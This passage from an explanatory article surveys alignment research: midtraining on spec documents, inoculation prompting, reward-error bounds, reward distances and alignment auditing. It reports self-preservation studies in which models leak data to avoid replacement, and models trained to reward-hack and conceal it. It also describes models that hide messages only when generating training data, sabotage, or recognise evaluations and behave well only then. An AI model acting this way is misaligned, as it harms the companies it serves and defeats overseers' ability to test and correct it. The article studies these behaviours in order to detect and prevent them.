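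In Bayesian terms, the documents change the prior over the two values. If both values predict a preference for cream cheese with probability 0.9, each example multiplies the odds between them by 0.9/0.9 = 1, so even ten thousand examples would not change the odds that the documents set.

But the documents might also make a model more pro-American by themselves, with no help from the cheese. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and separated the two effects. Suppose a model's pro-American score is 0.5 with neither kind of training, 0.6 with only the documents, 0.6 with only the cheese conversations and 0.9 with both. The combination then adds

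0.9 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.2

beyond the separate effects. Across six models and two values, this extra effect was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. On Llama it was 0.16 for the American value and −0.04 for affordability. The cheese result is therefore real for some models, but it's not something a developer could count on.

### From conversations to actions

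Li and colleagues then tested a scenario closer to a real danger, in which a model that handles a company's email discovers that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data. The demonstrations were single exchanges in which the model had no tools. The comparison method used demonstrations that included written reasoning about the spec.

| Model | Harmful actions before this training | Demonstrations with written reasoning | Midtraining and demonstrations |
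|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the demonstrations alone came close to this. Baines and colleagues measured the released models again and found rates of 3% and 11%, similar to the original figures, so these figures are better supported than the cheese result.

The researchers wrote this spec with self-preservation in mind. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The tests therefore show that a model can carry advice over from conversation to action, but they don't show that the method prevents failures its developers didn't anticipate.

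The advantage also depends on how many demonstrations the developer has. Li and colleagues varied the number from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens (words or parts of words). With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same result. On Qwen3-32B, though, demonstrations with written reasoning did as well once there were enough of them. Both methods were then close to zero harmful actions, so a harder test might still show a difference. These comparisons also don't count the documents as training data. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which compares documents about compassion for animals with question-and-answer pairs, has a similar imbalance. The model trained on documents received 5.12 million relevant tokens, and the other received about 0.19 million.

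### Rules, reasons and more rules

Developers disagree about whether a spec should state firm rules or explain the values behind them. Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. The first stated only the rules, and the second also explained the reasons for them. The third was as long as the second but divided the rules into many narrower ones. Both longer specs led to fewer harmful actions than the rules alone.

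Explaining the rules did more than making them more specific to prevent one particular fault, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with the more specific rules and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. This is some evidence for explaining rules, though more specific rules also helped and nobody has tried the comparison on many kinds of task.

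### How little it takes to undo the documents

Baines and colleagues also built a fictional shipping world in which a model assigns trading crews to voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter, which favours qualified crews with less work that year. Another described clerks who choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one model on each set, then fine-tuned both on 8,192 assignments in which both aims led to the same choice. When the aims later conflicted, the model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and the model trained on the profit documents chose the cheaper crew 92% of the time.

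The researchers then replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite aim. The first model followed the charter only 13% of the time after this change, despite training on 190 million tokens of documents. The second chose the cheaper crew 46% of the time.

A sensible learner might do the same, although this looks like a severe weakness. Suppose the learner starts out 99 to 1 in favour of the charter. It expects a clerk who follows the charter to pick the cheaper crew in 10% of conflicts, and a clerk who wants profit to do so in 90%. Each conflict resolved in favour of profit then divides the odds for the charter by 9, so after three of them the odds are about 7 to 1 in favour of profit. The 8,028 other examples contain no evidence either way. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels helped the agent learn the intended goal for the same reason. A few distinguishing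 examples have a large effect whether they are right or wrong, which is a problem for a developer whose data contain mistakes.

The documents still gave some protection in the email tests. When 2% of the demonstrations contradicted the spec, Qwen2.5-32B took harmful actions 31% of the time with midtraining and 65% without it. At 20%, midtraining no longer gave any improvement over the original model.

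The researchers also found it hard to instil rules that the documents described but the demonstrations never used. The charter had seven clauses, and the demonstrations covered five. Documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The improvement was smaller when the documents described those clauses without worked examples. This is discouraging, because developers want midtraining precisely for behaviour they can't demonstrate.

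Most of these results come from a single training run per condition, in a simple invented setting. Baines and colleagues used publicly known recipes and expect that large AI companies have better ones.

### Documents without demonstrations

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a less encouraging result. The researchers started with three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which fictional AIs behave well, trained another on the same number in which fictional AIs behave badly, and skipped this stage for the third. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

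On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked as expected, with the one trained on good AIs first and the one trained on bad AIs last. On most conversation tests, the first two copies scored about the same. On one test of concern for human wellbeing, the copy trained on bad AIs did better. The three copies' average scores on tests in which they acted as agents did not differ significantly.

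The researchers hypothesize that either kind of document might help a model recognize misbehaviour and so learn to avoid it later.

OpenAI's result doesn't directly contradict Li and colleagues, who also found that documents had little effect without demonstrations. OpenAI used stories about AIs instead of explanations of a spec, and the later training contained no examples of good conduct for the stories to explain. But the two studies conflict with the hope that a good prior will survive whatever training follows. Similarly, when Baines and colleagues replaced copying with reinforcement learning on the ambiguous shipping tasks, the effect of the documents on following the charter fell from 34% to 8% for a model that didn't reason first.

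### Rewarding the traits directly

Reinforcement learning can remove a value, but a developer can also use it to reward one. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They chose fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and generated realistic conversations in twelve fields, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer. They designed the conversations so that neither ordinary helpfulness nor a flat refusal would be enough. In one, a director wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots before a visit, and the model has to suggest something safer than updating all of them at once.

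These conversations replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, the new model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, by 9.1 percentage points on average. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

Two further experiments help to explain the result:

- *Health conversations only.* The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.
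- *A different reward for the same conversations.* When the reward was for general helpfulness and following instructions, none of ten representative evaluations improved significantly. Rewarding the chosen traits improved seven of them.

The second experiment suggests that the reward mattered more than the subject of the conversations.

One drawback was that the model became more cautious, and its refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. The added refusals don't account for the whole improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered.

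The new model was also harder to steer towards harm. Prompting for bad medical guidance lowered its average score by 0.12, compared with 0.25 for the ordinary model, while prompting for careful guidance helped both about equally. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the new model's score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not been through reinforcement learning. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore acknowledge that any long period of reinforcement learning might have had this effect.

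Like Li and colleagues, they found that training on ordinary conversations can improve behaviour in very different settings. They tested more kinds of behaviour, but many of their evaluations probably measure something close to honesty, which the training rewarded.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

The examples a developer needs sometimes also teach a model something bad. A collection of solved coding tasks, for instance, may include solutions that cheat. In *inoculation prompting*, the developer adds a description of the unwanted trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", to the training prompt and leaves it out when the model is in use.

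As with the insecure code requested for a security course, the prompt makes the bad answer something an obedient model would write, so learning from that answer is less likely to make the model malicious in general.

Another, more mechanical explanation is that a prompt that makes a bad answer more likely leaves less for the model to learn in training. Suppose a model would normally give a bad answer with probability 0.01. Its loss on that answer is −log 0.01, or about 4.6, and training has to change the model a good deal to reduce it. If the prompt raises the probability to 0.6, the loss is only about 0.5.

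*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that prompts describing the assistant as malicious reduced emergent misalignment to nearly zero. The prompt "You are evil" worked much less well, which surprised the researchers. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites evidence that a prompt works better if it brings out the trait strongly before training, but finds that many prompts do not, perhaps because the model refuses. Asking for "a villainous and wicked advisor" was more effective than the other phrasings the researchers tried.

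### Has the trait gone, or is it waiting for the prompt?

Critics argue that part of the benefit comes from the model learning to behave differently when one fixed prompt is present. Suppose every training answer is both playful and in French, and the developer wants to keep only the French. If every example starts with "Give a playful response", the model may learn to answer playfully in French after those words, and to answer as it did before training when they are absent. In a test without the prompt, the playfulness would be gone, but the French would be gone too.

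Experiments support the critics' view that conditioning contributes to the effect. In some cases, even an irrelevant fixed prompt suppressed what the model had learned. Replacing a fixed inoculation prompt with many paraphrases often restored the wanted trait but usually brought back some of the unwanted one too. The critics don't claim that conditioning explains the whole effect, and they couldn't determine how much it explains.

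*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that a model trained with inoculation can seem aligned but still give misaligned answers under certain prompts. The researchers trained models on the harmless facts that lead a model to identify itself as Hitler, adding a prompt that asked them to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might. When tested without that prompt, no model called itself Hitler, and misaligned answers fell from 11% to 2%. With the prompt, the models identified as Hitler 90% of the time. Some other prompts raised misaligned answers to 13%, slightly above the rate without inoculation.

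A prompt can trigger misaligned behaviour without exactly matching the training prompt. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented word for a quarantined setting in the training prompt. Misaligned behaviour could return when a prompt mentioned "quarantine mode", and often even when the prompt said that the model was not in quarantine. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that a prompt is more likely to bring the behaviour back if it puts the model in an internal state similar to its state during training, and that this similarity predicts the behaviour better than similar wording does. The evidence is a correlation in one family of models, but it suggests that a developer can't find every trigger by searching for paraphrases.

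Inoculation therefore works better for reducing a trait in ordinary use than for removing it. It offers less protection when users can write their own prompts.

### Staying close to earlier behaviour

A developer can also penalize training for changing behaviour outside the task. A typical loss is

L(task) + λ · KL(p₀ ‖ p),

where p₀ and p are the probabilities that the original and new models give to possible answers on a separate set of examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL is zero when the two models agree. If the original gives a safe answer a probability of 0.9 and an unsafe one 0.1, a new model that gives them 0.6 and 0.4 incurs a penalty of about 0.23λ. One that gives them 0.89 and 0.11 incurs only about 0.0005λ.

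In 2025, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways to teach a model a task without side effects. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and tried to confine the harm to medicine, using about 300 examples of good behaviour on other subjects. Mixing these into the training data wasn't enough, because the model learned to do well on those examples but not to behave well more generally. Giving them enough weight to prevent harm outside medicine made the model worse at the medical task. A KL penalty gave the best compromise, ahead of more complicated methods, but with every method, learning the task better meant more side effects.

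In their second experiment, they trained a small model, Gemma-2b-it, to find greatest common divisors, using data that looked harmless. In some examples, the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. These answers were always right, so the examples fitted both "confirm correct answers" and "agree with the user". The model got better at mathematics, but it also began to confirm wrong answers, including some about capital cities and medicine, even when it could give the right ones.

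Researchers tried to stop the model from agreeing with wrong answers about common divisors by using examples in which the assistant corrected users about capitals. Only corrections about common divisors stopped it. A penalty reliably restricts the model only on examples similar to those where the developer applies it.

### What the developer has to know

Midtraining requires a developer to know the intended value well enough to explain it, and to know that the later examples don't contradict it. Rewarding traits requires less explanation, but someone has to recognize good behaviour in cases where it conflicts with what users ask for. For inoculation, the developer has to identify the unwanted trait before training and find words that bring it out. A penalty requires a model that already behaves well and examples close to where training might spoil that behaviour, but nobody has to name the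 trait.

The common-divisor data show how hard even these requirements are to meet. A developer who noticed that the users were always right could write about honest correction in the spec, reward it, inoculate the model against flattery or, most simply, add some users who are wrong. A developer who didn't notice could use only the penalty, which would help only if the examples chosen for some other reason happened to include a mistaken user with a similar question.

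## Checking which objective was learned

A developer who never noticed that the users in the training data were always right can still find out what the model learned, by asking it to confirm a wrong answer. "Confirm correct answers" and "agree with the user" call for different replies there. The general procedure has four steps:

1. List the objectives that would have led to the same behaviour in training.
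2. Build situations in which they call for different behaviour.
3. Make sure the system is capable of each behaviour, then record what it does.
4. State which objectives the result excludes.

It is easy to claim too much at the last step. Suppose the delivery robot takes 100 metres of pavement over 150 metres of dirt track. This excludes the stay-on-dirt objective the engineer had in mind, which penalised each metre of pavement twice as much as a metre of dirt. But if the robot's penalty for pavement is r times its penalty for dirt, the choice shows only that 100r < 150, so r is below 1.5. A robot with r = 1.3 would make the same choice and still go 120 metres along dirt to avoid 100 metres of pavement. If the robot also took the pavement over 110 metres of dirt, the limit would fall to 1.1. Neither test measures its penalty for gravel.

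If the robot stops at the kerb, the test doesn't rule out any objective, because the robot may be unable to climb the kerb. METR had the same difficulty with the model that cheated on its coding tasks.

### A useless key and a mental map

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* includes tests of this kind. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had to move through a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door, so that the objectives "reach the goal" and "collect keys" no longer led to the same behaviour. The agent picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a key on it, the agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time.

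These results rule out a strong drive to collect keys. They also suggest that the agent isn't quite indifferent to them, perhaps because keys usually mean progress in games.

An agent may waste a move because it is wrong about where the goal is, rather than because it is pursuing a different goal. To check for such mistakes, the researchers trained a small network, called a *probe*, to reconstruct the grid from the agent's activations. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so many moves that seemed to serve a different goal may have come from mistakes about the grid.

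The real grid still predicted the agent's moves better than the reconstructed one. The researchers think this is because they reduced a blurred estimate of each position to a single square. Allowing several candidate squares improved the match, but it also makes a chance match more likely. Changing the activations in a single layer had no effect on the agent's moves, so the probe shows what information is present but not that the agent uses it to choose them.

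### How a small error becomes a large regret

If a system has an explicit learned reward, a developer can check the reward itself, usually by measuring its error on data held back from training. This can miss a serious fault. Suppose there are 10,000 possible routes, all equally common in the data, with true returns between 0 and 1. The learned reward is off by 0.01 on all but one of them. The exception crosses a thinly frozen pond. Its true return is 0, but the learned reward gives it 2. The average error is

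(9,999 × 0.01 + 2) / 10,000 ≈ 0.0102,

compared with 0.01 if the pond route had been scored like the rest. A random test set of 1,000 routes has a 90% chance of not including the pond at all. A planner that maximizes the learned reward will choose it every time, and if the best route is worth 1, the regret is 1, the worst possible.

We can work out how small the average error would have to be to rule this out. Let x* be the best route, x̂ the one the planner chooses and e(x) the size of the error on route x. The planner chose x̂ because the learned reward scored it at least as high as x*, so the regret is at most e(x*) + e(x̂). If every route makes up at least a share d of the data, the average error ε is at least d times that sum. Therefore

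regret ≤ ε/d.

In the example, this gives 0.0102 × 10,000 = 102, which is not useful because returns only go up to 1. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, the developer would need an average error below 0.00001. A language model can write so many different replies that no realistic test could show that the error is small enough.

The danger also depends on how hard the system optimizes. If it draws 10 routes at random and takes the one with the highest learned reward, it has a 0.1% chance of ending up on the pond. If it draws 10,000, the chance is 63%.

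Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) give the general reason in *STARC*: a test set shows only that the reward is accurate on similar data, and optimizing the reward changes the data. Training an agent on the learned reward and watching it can also mislead, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. The agent may behave badly because training failed, even though the reward is good. It may also behave well under a bad reward that ranks only the best option correctly, until that option becomes unavailable.

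### Distances between rewards

In a benchmark, researchers know the true reward, so they can compare it with the learned one directly. But subtracting one from the other doesn't show whether they lead to the same behaviour. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes its values greatly without changing behaviour, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs differ only slightly but lead to opposite behaviour.

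Gleave and colleagues' measure, *EPIC* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes potential shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

S, S′ and A are random states and actions. Any potential added to a state raises some of these terms and lowers others by the same amount. Suppose a robot moves between X and Y, gets a reward of 1 for every step that ends at Y, and has a discount factor of 0.9. Shaping with a potential of 2 at Y and 0 at X changes most of the rewards, but the corrected rewards are the same with or without shaping.

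| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Either one after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| X to X | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| X to Y | 1 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Y to X | 0 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Y to Y | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over a chosen sample of steps, and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't depend on the scale of either reward. The two rewards in the table are 0.31 apart before the correction and 0 apart after it.

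The regret from optimizing the wrong reward is at most

16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ the overall size of the true reward. K is a number large enough that the best policies under the two rewards never take any step more than K times as often as the sample does. The bound holds even in new environments, but the pond now reappears in K. If a policy crosses the pond 10,000 times as often as the sample does, K is at least 10,000 and the bound says very little.

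Outside benchmarks, nobody has the true reward to compare a learned reward with. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and putting more trust in those that form a large cluster. But rewards learned from the same flawed comparisons could all contain the same mistake.

*STARC* distances also ignore redistribution over next states, so the two versions of the earlier gamble, which have the same average, are at distance 0, whereas EPIC generally gives them a nonzero distance. But a STARC distance applies to only one environment, so a developer who plans to use the reward elsewhere has to recalculate the distance using the odds in the new environment.

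If the STARC distance is d, choosing policies by the wrong reward can lose at most U × d, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, and for some pair of policies it loses at least L × d. U and L are positive constants for a given environment. Skalse and Abate's 0-to-1 scale for ambiguity sets is a measure of this kind.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. A standard STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with regret, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. In a simulated reaching task with continuous movement, they had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimate was 0.90 for two equivalent rewards, whose true distance is 0, and 1.71 for two exactly opposite rewards. The estimates ranked the rewards sensibly, but an engineer couldn't use one as a guarantee.

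### Inferring a language model's training reward

A fine-tuned language model contains no written reward to compare with the intended one. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to infer a reward from the model's outputs. They trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to be less toxic, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then looked for a linear reward that scored non-toxic outputs from the trained model above toxic outputs from the original model. The inferred rewards separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

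Retraining the smaller model with its inferred reward lowered the probability of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.2%, close to the 6.7% achieved by training with the classifier. For the larger model, the classifier had lowered it only from 23.7% to 22.2%, so there was little effect to reproduce.

The researchers chose their examples knowing that toxicity was the difference to look for, which an auditor looking for an unknown objective can't do. The answer was also ambiguous. Eight of the 60 rewards saved during the fitting classified sentences about equally well, but some of the eight mainly penalized toxic sentences and others mainly rewarded harmless ones. This variety more likely reflects gaps in the evidence than differences in what people want, because a single classifier had supplied the true reward. Joselowitz and colleagues, however, attribute it to such differences and regard it as a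 strength.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) keep a probability distribution over rewards instead of choosing one. They use the Bradley–Terry formula to compare outputs from before and after training. The width of the distribution measures the remaining ambiguity, and if it widens as new data arrive, something may be wrong with the model. They also use the uncertainty to flag unfamiliar prompts. They report that training with the inferred reward reduced toxicity about as well as training with the original reward.

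Their approximation treats the uncertainty about each weight as independent, so it can hide the ambiguity it is supposed to measure. Suppose politeness and blandness always increase together in the data. The data then determine the sum of their two weights but not the difference. If each weight starts with a variance of 1, the difference starts with a variance of 2 and stays there however much data is collected. With enough data to cut each weight's approximate variance to 0.01, the approximation gives the difference a variance of only 0.02. The auditor would conclude that the ambiguity was almost gone, even though the data still didn't show whether the model had learned to be polite or bland.

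*IR$^3$* (2026) infers a reward by training a network to pick out the trained model's response from among responses by the original model. In theory, this reward is the logarithm of the factor by which training changed the response's probability, plus a constant for each prompt. A response that became four times as likely gets log 4, or about 1.4, plus the constant. The reward describes what changed on the prompts tested, but the paper acknowledges that several rewards can lead to the same behaviour.

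### Searching for a planted objective

Auditors usually don't know which rival objectives to list. Researchers can test how well auditors cope with this by planting an objective in a model and asking people who haven't been told what it is to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model that pursued reward hacking and was trained further to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in that study found the objective.

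One technique from that study has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Training a model not to confess mostly affects what it writes as an assistant, so the user message it writes may reveal what the training conversations were about.

A human team can play this game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Researchers have therefore begun to use AI agents as auditors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. *AuditBench* allows a larger comparison, with 14 behaviours planted in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models by combining each behaviour with two ways of teaching it (example conversations or documents describing it) and two ways of training the model not to confess it. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten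 guesses, succeeding if any of them was right.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that generates varied text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that prompts the target to write user messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that supplies openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
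| Activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

Steering towards honesty did harm because the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false reports. Tools that read the model's activations helped in some cases but never matched the best prompting tools overall.

The results depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer who tested an auditing tool only on the easy models would greatly overestimate how well it works on harder ones.

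Finding evidence was often easier than interpreting it. In one case, the planted behaviour was writing code that passes only the tests given. A tool that reads activations pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never listed the planted behaviour as a possible explanation.

A learned objective is much easier to find when researchers already know which prompts bring it out. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports finding features for three planted objectives, including promoting an invented dessert brand, in each of two models. Suppressing those features removed the behaviour completely. But the researchers collected the activations from prompts they knew would bring out each objective.

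Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the audit that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two harmless ones. None of the saboteurs was trained to hide its aims, so the result doesn't show how well the audit would work on a model that hid them.

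### Predicting what training will teach

An auditor could make a better list of rival objectives if someone could predict how a model will generalize before training it. Putting the training examples in a prompt is a poor substitute for fine-tuning on them, since emergent misalignment appears after fine-tuning but not when the examples are only in the prompt.

Researchers have instead tried training a model on the results of many fine-tuning runs. Given examples of bad career advice and a question about finance, for instance, the model learns to give the answer that a copy fine-tuned on that advice gave. A model with four billion parameters learned to predict how harmful such answers would be, even for subjects it hadn't trained on. One with half a billion parameters did no better than a guess based on average results. A person could probably have made many of the same predictions, though.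 The researchers wanted to test the method on generalization that would surprise people, but they couldn't reproduce any in models of up to 14 billion parameters.

### What a clean result leaves open

No finite set of tests can exclude every rival objective, because there is always one that matches the intended objective in all the tests and differs from it everywhere else. Most such objectives are too contrived for training to produce, but training can produce some narrow ones. For example, one of the models in *AuditBench* hides messages in its output only when the context suggests that it is generating training data.

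A developer can at least put an upper bound on how often the failures occur. If the tests are a random sample of the situations in which people will use the system, and it passes all n of them, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After a thousand tests with no failures, the bound is about 0.3%. To rule out a failure that occurs once in a million uses, the developer would need about three million tests with no failures.

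This calculation assumes that the system behaves the same way in a test as in use. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns that a system with the wrong goal might behave well in a test, or fail it on purpose, if that served the goal. Sheshadri and colleagues cite several models built to study this, including some that deliberately underperform and one by Hua and colleagues (2025) that can tell when it is being evaluated. Hua and colleagues tried to steer their model to act as it would in ordinary use.

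Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary situations but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 95% of tests. It will misbehave in only 0.05% of tests and has a 61% chance of passing a thousand in a row. A developer who knows how often the model recognizes tests can correct for this by counting only the 50 or so tests it didn't recognize, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.3% to 6%. Even 6% is too low if the situations in which the model would misbehave are also the ones that look most like tests.
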